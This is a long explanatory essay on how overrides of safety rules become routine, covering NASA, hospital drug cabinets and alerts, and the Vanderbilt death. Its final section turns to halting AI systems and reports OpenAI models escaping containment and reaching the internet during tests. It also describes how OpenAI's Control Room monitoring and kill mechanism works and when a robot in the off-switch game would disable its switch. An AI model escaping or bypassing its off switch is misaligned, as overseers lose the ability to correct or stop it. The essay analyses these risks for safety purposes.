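In July the Korea Exchange resisted calls to abolish the sidecar. It argued that the sidecar's main purpose is to keep shocks in the futures market from spreading to shares, but was open to improving the system if necessary (박, 2026, *"올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*). The 5% threshold and five-minute suspension were still in force on 28 October, when the exchange suspended program buying at 9:53 a.m. after strong results from the chipmaker SK hynix helped push prices up (The Korea Times, 2026, *KRX activates buy-side sidecar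 for KOSPI on sharp rise*).

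## How an exception becomes routine

Korea's sidecars became common because share prices moved more, without anyone changing their habits. But when people decide on each override themselves, a rare exception can become routine even if conditions stay the same.

Suppose a hospital ward keeps its drugs in a locked, computerised cabinet that normally releases only those a pharmacist has approved for the patient. One night a patient is in severe pain, and the pharmacist hasn't yet reviewed the doctor's order for morphine. A nurse uses the override, and the patient gets relief without any harm. The next time the pharmacist is slow, the nurse uses it again, though the pain is only moderate, because it worked before. Colleagues notice how quick it is. Within months, nurses are using the override for drugs that nobody needs urgently, and new staff learn it as the normal way to get a drug. Because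 patients get their drugs on time, managers see no reason to hire a second night pharmacist, and a nurse who wants to follow the rule now has to wait longer than before.

In this invented example, each nurse compares the latest use of the override with the one before it, which was only slightly more urgent, so nobody ever decides to abandon the rule. The last step is the hardest to reverse, because by then the ward doesn't have enough pharmacists to work without the override.

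### Normalization of deviance at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its O-ring requirements instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. The waiver was an override because it allowed launches that the written requirements would have prevented.

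Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the erosion didn't alarm the people who knew about it. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Unusually bad damage seemed to come from circumstances too rare to recur. Once erosion became frequent, they took its regularity as a sign that the joint was behaving predictably.

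NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule left no time for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior managers also knew about the erosion, but they depended on the project engineers to interpret it. Each time, reviewers accepted the engineers' judgement that the shuttle was safe to fly, and the next review started from it. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the organisation's structure obscured how serious the problem was without anyone hiding it.

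Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* describes a similar loosening of the rules for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule certified an engine for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failure, and US aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA found cracks in one pump's blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, then made 1,375 seconds the limit. Officials pointed to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, but two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Officials finally argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, which meant that no engine had ever failed.

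Feynman acknowledged that this might have been safe, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades and none had broken. But nobody knew whether cracks would always grow that slowly.

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia because a piece of foam had hit it during launch. Foam had also come off on earlier flights, and NASA had learned to accept it in much the same way. After Challenger, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions had moved to other jobs or retired early, and NASA had set up better systems for tracking faults. But its safety offices still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. Vaughan concludes that replacing people and procedures had left the main causes in place.

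### Practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, described a related process after studying a 1994 accident in which two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The written plan for the no-fly zone relied on every unit following the same rules, but over about three years units had adapted those rules to their own work. Helicopter crews regularly entered the zone before the fighters had checked it and used an identification code meant for flying outside it.

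Snook called this gradual separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". Each group's habits can work well for years if the groups rarely depend on each other. They become dangerous when the groups suddenly have to work together, because each assumes the others are following the written procedure.

The engineers Vaughan studied knew about the erosion and persuaded themselves to accept it. In practical drift, people may not know that their habit departs from a rule. Overrides are vulnerable to practical drift because one department's override may rely on another department's check. A ward that skips the pharmacist's review may still be fairly safe if nurses scan every drug at the bedside, but not if the nurses take the drug to a department without a scanner.

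### Why a clean record misleads

If each use of an override has a chance p of causing an accident, and the uses are independent, the chance that n uses pass without an accident is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each use of an override carries a 1 in 500 chance of an accident, about 82% of people who use it 100 times will see no accident.

A clean record also puts an upper bound on the accident rate. The usual 95% bound is the rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time. For 100 uses without an accident, solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.03, so the true rate could still be up to about 3%. For larger numbers of uses, dividing 3 by the number of uses gives nearly the same bound.

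| Uses without an accident | Highest accident rate still plausible (95% bound) | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 98% |
| 100 | 3% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 5% |

It takes about 1,500 uses without an accident to rule out an accident rate of 1 in 500. Few people use an emergency override that often, and those who do should expect about three accidents if the rate really is 1 in 500.

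A clean record should therefore change our estimate of the risk only slightly. Suppose you think an override is equally likely to cause an accident once in 500 uses or once in 10,000. After 100 uses without an accident, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 45%.

An organisation can learn more about an override's risk than any one user can. If 40 nurses each use an override 100 times, an accident rate of 1 in 500 uses produces about eight accidents, but about 33 of the nurses will see none. To detect the risk, the organisation has to count the uses as well as the accidents and recognise that the accidents have a common cause.

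NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger accident. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss, so the record gave managers almost no reason to prefer their own figure. At 95% confidence, that record only rules out a loss rate above about 12% per flight.

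Near misses are more informative than clean flights. Feynman pointed out that a system with a fairly high failure rate will usually show troubles and near failures before a disaster. NASA had such warnings but treated them as reassurance. In a test, an O-ring had to erode three times as far as in the worst case considered before it failed, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to claiming the same safety factor for a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, when the bridge was not supposed to crack at all and so has no safety factor left.

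The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same. At Bayer's plant in West Virginia, the earlier start-ups with a bypassed interlock were poor evidence of the risk in the fatal one, when the tank was nearly empty and the waste was much more concentrated.

Feynman likened NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan rejects the comparison because engineering analysis, as well as past success, had convinced people that the shuttle was safe, so they didn't think they were gambling. Both can be right, since Vaughan describes what people believed and Feynman questions whether the evidence justified it.

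### How often doctors override drug alerts

Hospital medication provides much more data than the shuttle did. When a doctor enters a prescription, software may warn of an allergy, a bad interaction with another drug or a wrong dose. The doctor can usually override the alert, often by selecting a reason.

Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found an override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated a rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

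Many of these overrides are correct, because the alert was wrong or didn't matter for that patient. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. In many of them, clinicians checked overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
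|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The ranges are so wide that an average would mean little. Hospitals use different alerts, and the studies used different criteria. Overrides of allergy alerts were usually appropriate, but overrides of alerts about kidney function or older patients often weren't.

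Few studies tracked what happened to patients. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined harm from drugs, and all five associated inappropriate overrides with more harm. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found only five studies that measured clinical outcomes.

A high share of appropriate overrides doesn't show that doctors read the alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts and judged only 28 of them, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share may be higher for alerts in general. If 70 of every 1,000 alerts matter, a doctor who reads them all and responds correctly will override 93% of them, and every override will be appropriate. If another doctor dismisses 93% of the alerts at random, about 93% of those overrides will still be appropriate.

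| | Reads every alert | Dismisses 93% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 930 | 930 |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 100% | 93% |
| Important alerts heeded, out of 70 | 70 | About 5 |

The two doctors have the same override rate, and a reviewer would approve 93% of the careless doctor's overrides. To tell them apart, a hospital has to check how many of the important alerts each one heeds.

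Real doctors seem to fall between these extremes. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a 2025 survey, over half admitted that they sometimes delete alerts without reading them thoroughly. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. The rate was 98.5% for alerts about life-threatening reactions, nearly the same as for milder ones. This looks like habit, although some records of severe allergies may also have been wrong.

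Clinicians were much more selective about overriding a narrower alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. The rate was the same in 2024 as in 2020, so overrides don't always become more common with time. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% of the others.

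One of the most common reasons for overriding a drug alert is that the patient has taken the drug before without harm. This can be good evidence that the patient isn't allergic, because an allergic patient would probably have reacted. It is weaker evidence against a rare complication such as internal bleeding, because even 100 uses without harm can't rule out a 1 in 500 risk.

### A death at Vanderbilt

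In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used the override on a dispensing cabinet and took out a paralysing drug instead of the sedative Versed. The patient, Charlene Murphey, was 75 and recovering from a brain bleed. She needed the sedative for a scan because she was claustrophobic.

Federal inspectors later found that the order for Versed was in the system at 2:47 p.m. on 26 December and that a pharmacist approved it at 2:49. From then on, a nurse could have taken the drug from the cabinet without an override.

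The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, was training a new colleague and talking to them as she searched. She typed "VE" for Versed, but the cabinet listed drugs by generic name, and Versed's is midazolam. When she found nothing, she switched to the override, which opened a much larger list of drugs. She typed "VE" again and chose the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The cabinet recorded the withdrawal at 2:59.

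The protective rule had hidden vecuronium because no doctor had ordered it for Murphey, and it had not blocked anything she needed. The override removed both that protection and the pharmacist's check. A search that recognised brand names would have made the override unnecessary.

Several later checks also failed. According to prosecutors' documents described in Michigan Public's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry* (2022), Vaught overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings or pop-ups about a paralysing drug. Vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid, while Versed is already liquid, and the cap of the vecuronium vial carried a warning. UF Health's *The Vanderbilt Case* (2022) adds that Vaught looked for a scanner to check the drug against the patient's wristband, but the radiology department had none. Vaught gave the injection and left. Staff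 called for emergency help at 3:29, half an hour after Vaught withdrew the drug, and Murphey died early the next morning.

Witnesses disagreed about how normal such overrides were. Vaught told the state nursing board that the hospital had instructed nurses to use them to get around delays caused by a new records system. She said Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 overrides in three days and that nurses couldn't get even a bag of fluids without one. Another former Vanderbilt nurse, called by the prosecution, testified that all the hospital's nurses faced delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*. But the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before the death.

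All of this could be true. If nurses used overrides every day because of the delays, they could easily have kept doing so out of habit after the repair. The cabinets' logs should show whether overrides fell after that, but Vanderbilt has never confirmed or denied that it widely used overrides to get around the delays.

The cabinet displayed a warning in a red box that overrides were for urgent orders. A nurse who sees the same warning when fetching fluids will soon learn to ignore it. That doesn't explain why Vaught missed the warnings about paralysis, but people who dismiss many routine warnings may also read unusual ones less carefully.

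In March 2022, a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. Taylor (2023), in *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*, reports that Vaught had already lost her licence and was sentenced to three years' probation. A state investigator testified that health officials thought Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the hospital received no punishment. The prosecution may make other nurses more careful with overrides, but it may also make them less willing to report mistakes, and it did nothing about the causes that other hospitals share. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* warns that the same kind of error could happen anywhere, given the weaknesses common in hospitals.

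### Attempts to reduce overrides

A hospital can limit which drugs an override releases. After Murphey's death, Vanderbilt took vecuronium off its override list but left a similar drug, rocuronium, because doctors may need it immediately to insert a breathing tube. When inspectors visited in November 2018, a pharmacist typed "RO" and the drawer opened. Lorie Brown, a former president of the American Association of Nurse Attorneys, argued that nurses should never be able to get vecuronium by override. The hospital's concern about delay is reasonable, but it could have kept rocuronium in a separate emergency kit, so that nobody looking for a sedative would come across it.

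Makers of dispensing cabinets responded by letting hospitals require up to five letters in an override search. Three letters would have separated Versed from vecuronium. Two years after the Vanderbilt error, another nurse typed only the first few letters and confused Versed with verapamil, whose names first differ at the fourth letter. That patient survived. Requiring more letters makes it harder to pick the wrong drug, but it doesn't reduce the number of overrides.

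American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets* describes a hospital that adopted this rule. Overrides there were most common in areas such as the emergency department and the recovery unit, but the cabinets in those areas weren't linked to patients' orders, so every withdrawal looked like an override. A hospital should check for this before blaming staff for high numbers.

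Staff override dispensing cabinets even when there is no emergency. A study summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, found that many overrides in a children's emergency department were avoidable and not urgent. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review of these cabinets, lists queues, confusing rules and late prescriptions among the causes. It also describes a proposal to make nurses give a clinical reason before each override. This would help administrators find technical faults if somebody read the reasons, but hospitals often failed to read those given for overrides of patient records.

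The most direct remedy for drug alerts is to show fewer of them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which reviewers judged 92% insignificant. The centre redesigned the system and cut alerts by 75%, after which doctors accepted more of them. If the centre removed only insignificant alerts, the share that mattered rose from about one in twelve to about one in three. But cutting alerts doesn't always help this much. The 2024 analysis that found a 90% override rate included systems that had already reduced their alerts significantly.

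A hospital can also block the prescription instead of warning the doctor. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all alerts improved prescribing. But in one study, doctors could hardly override an alert meant to stop them from combining the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic. The alert reduced overrides, as intended, but it also prevented some necessary ones, which delayed urgent treatment for four patients.

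Other proposals include ranking alerts by severity and using machine learning to hide alerts that a particular doctor tends to dismiss. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) found only single-site studies of these methods. Learning from a doctor's past responses seems risky because software can't easily distinguish good judgement from habit. If a doctor has been dismissing important alerts, the software may stop showing them, which would lower the override rate without making patients safer.

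### Convenience, concealment and hostile use

Most of the misuse described so far is by people who want to do legitimate work faster and usually don't hide it. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes similar shortcuts that don't involve the override. Some staff open a cabinet through the stock-counting function, or take drugs for several patients while the door is open. If a hospital restricts overrides without fixing the delays, staff may turn to these methods, which leave a less accurate record.

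Concealment means keeping others from learning about an override or its consequences. Vaught admitted the error the same day. But KFF Health News reports that Vanderbilt did not tell state or federal regulators, although the law required it to, and that the medical examiner's office heard nothing about vecuronium and recorded a natural death. The settlement barred the family from discussing the case publicly. Regulators learned of the error from an anonymous tip in October 2018, ten months after it happened. Whatever the hospital's reasons, the delay deprived other hospitals of time to change their cabinets.

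Hostile use is deliberate harm or theft, such as when an employee overrides a cabinet to steal opioids or an intruder steals an emergency account. Making the approved route faster won't stop these people, because they aren't bypassing it to save time. A hospital has to limit what each person can withdraw and compare withdrawals with the drugs patients received.

When staff override controls for convenience so often that no one can review each case, overrides used to steal or to hide a mistake are harder to detect. Reducing routine overrides is therefore worthwhile even if almost all of them are harmless. Severe punishment for convenience overrides can also make misuse harder to detect, because staff who fear it have a reason to conceal what they do.

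### The case for workarounds

Researchers in resilience engineering, which studies how people keep complex systems working, object to treating departures from rules mainly as a danger. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist and one of the field's founders, argues that things usually go right because people adjust their work to conditions the rules don't cover. The same kinds of adjustment occasionally contribute to an accident. Investigators who study only accidents will find a broken rule nearly every time and may conclude that breaking it caused the accident, without noticing how often doing so did no harm or helped.

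Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, adds that people often apply the label "deviance" in hindsight. The same override might have counted as good nursing if the patient had lived. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the warning that mattered, but the people involved saw it among many others that didn't. They were usually doing what seemed sensible and what their colleagues did.

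Nursing research gives this view some support. *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025) attributes workarounds to rules and technology whose designers imagine how care is delivered instead of asking the people who deliver it. The four delayed patients also show that strict compliance can do harm.

Vaughan agrees with much of this. She found that NASA's staff believed they had followed all the rules, and that flying with the flaws looked deviant only to outsiders after the accidents. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she complains that attention to rule violations distracted people from how engineers and managers came to see the danger as normal.

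An organisation that writes down its rules can recognise deviance from them before anybody is hurt, though it may find that the rule needs to change. NASA knew before the accident that the O-rings were not supposed to erode, because it had to waive its own requirements. Vanderbilt's cabinet displayed its rule about urgent orders at every such override.

A workaround can also keep patients safe now while making a later accident more likely. *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* (2026) argues that when clinicians successfully compensate for a bad design, the system seems to work, so nobody repairs it. A nurse who overrides a slow medication cabinet helps the patient but hides the delay from the managers who could fix it.

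Researchers could test whether a particular override is better explained by skilful adaptation or by habit. If staff are adapting skilfully, they should override less where the danger is greater, and stop once the problem that required overrides is fixed. If the override has become a habit, its use should differ little between dangerous and harmless cases and stay high after the fix. Overrides of the painkiller alert fit skilful adaptation fairly well, since doctors treated different patients differently, while overrides of the allergy alerts look more like habit.

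A researcher could test for hindsight bias by giving reviewers the same override records with and without the outcome. If reviewers call an override reckless only when they know the patient died, Dekker's objection is strong. If they can pick out the risky overrides without knowing the outcome, a hospital could use such reviews to prevent accidents.

The most useful evidence would come from comparing patients in a random sample of overrides, most of them uneventful, with similar patients whose nurses waited for approval. Researchers would need to count harm from delay as well as harm from the wrong drug. Accident reports leave out both the overrides that helped and the patients who suffered because nobody used one, so they can't provide this comparison.

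## Stopping an AI system

Most of the overrides that became routine in hospitals and at NASA lifted a restriction. An order to stop an AI system imposes one, so the main danger is that the order comes too late, has no effect or never comes. Someone or something has to notice the problem, and a person or program with the authority has to order a halt. The order then has to reach the right machines, and afterwards someone has to decide whether the system may run again.

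AI developers need this channel even before they release a model. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The models reached the internet through an internal service for software packages. Agents that should have been isolated from each other also used the service as a message board. It became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

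### How Control Room halts a job

OpenAI has since announced Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. It is one of the protections the company described in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026.

An AI agent has to request output from its model each time it decides what to do next, and OpenAI's Control Room stops the agent by refusing these requests. As 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains, monitoring software examines the model's reasoning and actions, and if it finds a serious problem, it can send the ID of the agent's job to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. This works even if the researchers who wrote the job's program forgot to include a stop function.

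A halt may not take effect for up to 35 seconds because the permission check relies on cached data, which may be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

Control Room fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no output until it is working again. An agent that disabled it would therefore stop itself. The valve on the steam locomotive Tangmere did the opposite, since opening it let the train run without its automatic brakes.

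The drawback is that one fault can stop all of OpenAI's frontier research. That seems acceptable, because halting a research job mostly wastes time and money. A company using a model to run a chemical plant would need something else to take over before the model stopped. OpenAI has separate procedures for taking a model offline in its public services.

### Where the time goes

The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system orders a halt. On 20 September 2026, most of the delay came from other steps. An agent working on a training task that involved searching found that its environment's address system was misconfigured, and used it to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job kept running for about another two and a half hours. TechSpot's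 *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch failed.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, describes a rule for such cases. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams should pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the September alert was of this kind, the deadline passed about two hours before the job stopped.

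The table shows how many actions an agent could take during each delay at a rate of one every five seconds. That rate is hypothetical, but OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem.

| Time before the halt takes effect | Actions by one agent | Actions by 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 7 | 70,000 |
| 30 minutes | 360 | 3.6 million |
| 2.5 hours | 1,800 | 18 million |

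OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the alert and the teams each took their full 30 minutes, eliminating Control Room's 35 seconds would shorten the total delay by only about 1%.

Automating some halts would help much more. OpenAI's monitoring now stops a job without waiting for a person if it detects that a model has reached the internet. Automatic halts suit clear breaches, which software can recognise. People still have to judge ambiguous cases, such as when an agent writes an odd message to another agent but hasn't broken out of anything.

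The 30-minute rule makes sense for those cases because it makes a pause the default. Suppose that pausing a job for an hour costs $100,000 and that letting a real escape continue for an hour costs $10 million. If p is the chance that the escape is real, a pause is worthwhile when

p × $10,000,000 > (1 − p) × $100,000

which is true whenever p is above about 1%. A team that waited until an escape seemed more likely than not would wait far too long. But at that threshold nearly all pauses could be false alarms, and the staff might start to dismiss them as doctors dismiss drug alerts. The monitoring is expensive too. OpenAI estimated in August that it added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watched.

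### What a halt leaves running

Blocking requests to a model keeps it from choosing new actions but doesn't undo what it has already done. It doesn't recall an email the model has sent, and a program the model started may keep running on another computer. Incident responders therefore have to decide what else to stop.

| What they halt | What this prevents | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New decisions and messages | Programs that the agent already started |
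| Tools and network access | New effects on other systems | The model's reasoning and training |
| Training | Further changes to the model | Use of versions already saved |
| Every copy on the developer's computers | Any use there | Copies on other people's computers |

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in all research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. This was sensible while the company was investigating, because it didn't yet know which jobs could repeat the escape.

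Control Room can't reach copies outside OpenAI's systems. If a thief or an agent copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a computer elsewhere, the model could run there without OpenAI's permission. A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up this kind of stop. If a developer wants to be able to stop a model, protecting its weights from theft is therefore part of the override channel.

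### Who ends a pause

The decision to restart an AI system should usually require more evidence than the decision to stop it. One alarm can justify halting a job, but someone has to understand and repair the fault before the job is safe to resume. OpenAI kept training and evaluation of its most capable models paused from 20 September to 1 October 2026 while it investigated. It then added blocks in two independent layers, so that a mistake in one layer would not by itself open a route to the internet. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced on 23 October that training had resumed.

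The company had restarted work in stages after July, too. It examined research jobs one by one, and in August it was still holding many of those involving Astra, an upcoming model it thought might have critical hacking ability. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and feedback. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which argues from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI acknowledges that such a case is harder to make for AI models, because their behaviour can change unexpectedly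 as they become more capable.

An internal safety advisory group can review OpenAI's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These checks give some protection against a research team that wants to get back to work. But the whole company loses money and time during a pause, and in August OpenAI acknowledged that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. NASA's safety offices had a similar conflict of interest.

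Waymo has to satisfy a regulator before its driverless cars can return to California's freeways. A similar requirement for AI training would need inspectors who could understand the fault and had access to the company's systems. OpenAI has promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop. Until governments agree on an approach, the company with the most to gain from restarting training will usually also decide when restarting is safe.

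### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

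The requirement for a safe state matters because simply cutting the power may not provide one. If a hospital's triage software stops halfway through a queue of patients, somebody has to know which patients it hasn't assessed. Article 14 also requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This matters as much as the stop button, because people who only supervise a system can lose the skill to step in.

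Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 sets no maximum time for a stop, unlike California's 30-second limit for answering an emergency call about a driverless car. A single limit would be hard to choose for systems used for tasks as different as exam marking and surgery, but without a limit, a maker could comply with a stop that is too slow to prevent harm. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so Article 14 would not have covered a training run like the one OpenAI had to stop in September.

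### Would an AI system leave its off switch alone?

Control Room and Article 14's stop button are useful only if the AI system can't or won't interfere with them. Even a machine without a survival instinct can have a reason to interfere, because being shut down would stop it from finishing its task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

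*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) models this problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure whether the action it is considering would benefit them. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0.

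Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

If the robot waits for a human who never makes a mistake, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting is worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

This is still better than acting or switching itself off. The result changes if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good.

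| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Waiting for a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

In the second row, the robot does better by bypassing the fallible human. Waiting for the human would prevent harm worth 0.8 on average, but it would also stop good actions worth 1.9.

The same sums show how sure the robot has to be before it bypasses humans of differing reliability.

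| How often the human errs | Robot switches itself off if the probability is below | Robot acts without waiting if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never does | Never does |
| 5% | 10% | 97% |
| 20% | 33% | 89% |
| 40% | 57% | 75% |

Between the two thresholds, the robot waits for the human. That range narrows as the human gets less reliable and disappears when the human does no better than chance.

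Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never has a reason to disable its off switch, and it has a positive reason to keep the switch if it thinks its action might be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, it has a reason to wait for the human's decision only if the human never errs. The switch is valuable to the robot because the human's decision provides information, which is worth less if the robot already knows whether the action is good or if the human is often wrong.

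A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the same reasoning is dangerous in an overconfident robot. If the robot estimates a 0.95 probability that its action is good for the human, and the true probability is 0.6, it will act without waiting. The human's expected loss is then 2, whereas waiting would have given an expected gain of 3.2.

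A designer can't solve this just by making the robot doubt everything. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### What the game leaves out

The proof assumes that the robot's only aim is to benefit the human. A robot with any other aim would have no reason to treat the human's decision as useful information. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that a programming mistake in how the robot represents human values can also remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. This is a serious objection because people want an off switch mainly for when they have made such a mistake. Carey argues for a shutdown mechanism that works as long as one small, verified part of the system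 is correct. Control Room is similar in that it doesn't depend on the model's values.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out more and decide for itself. Even a robot that starts out uncertain may learn enough about people to pass the threshold for acting alone. In the example with a human who errs 20% of the time, the robot passes that threshold once it is 89% sure.

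The original paper assumed that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), other researchers called these assumptions typically unrealistic and worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of uncertainty and human error. The choice depends on only five statistics, but a designer would still have to estimate them for real people.

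In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates preferences, and the robot uses machine learning to estimate the human's values. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if its estimates include uncertainty. The paper concludes that developers shouldn't use machine learning models that ignore uncertainty. This is good advice, but uncertainty is not enough by itself, since the robot in the example is 5% unsure and still bypasses the human.

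Another approach is to make the robot indifferent to being switched off, so that it gains nothing by interfering. Soares and colleagues tried this in *Corrigibility* (2015). According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares's group could achieve was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, and so might do either.

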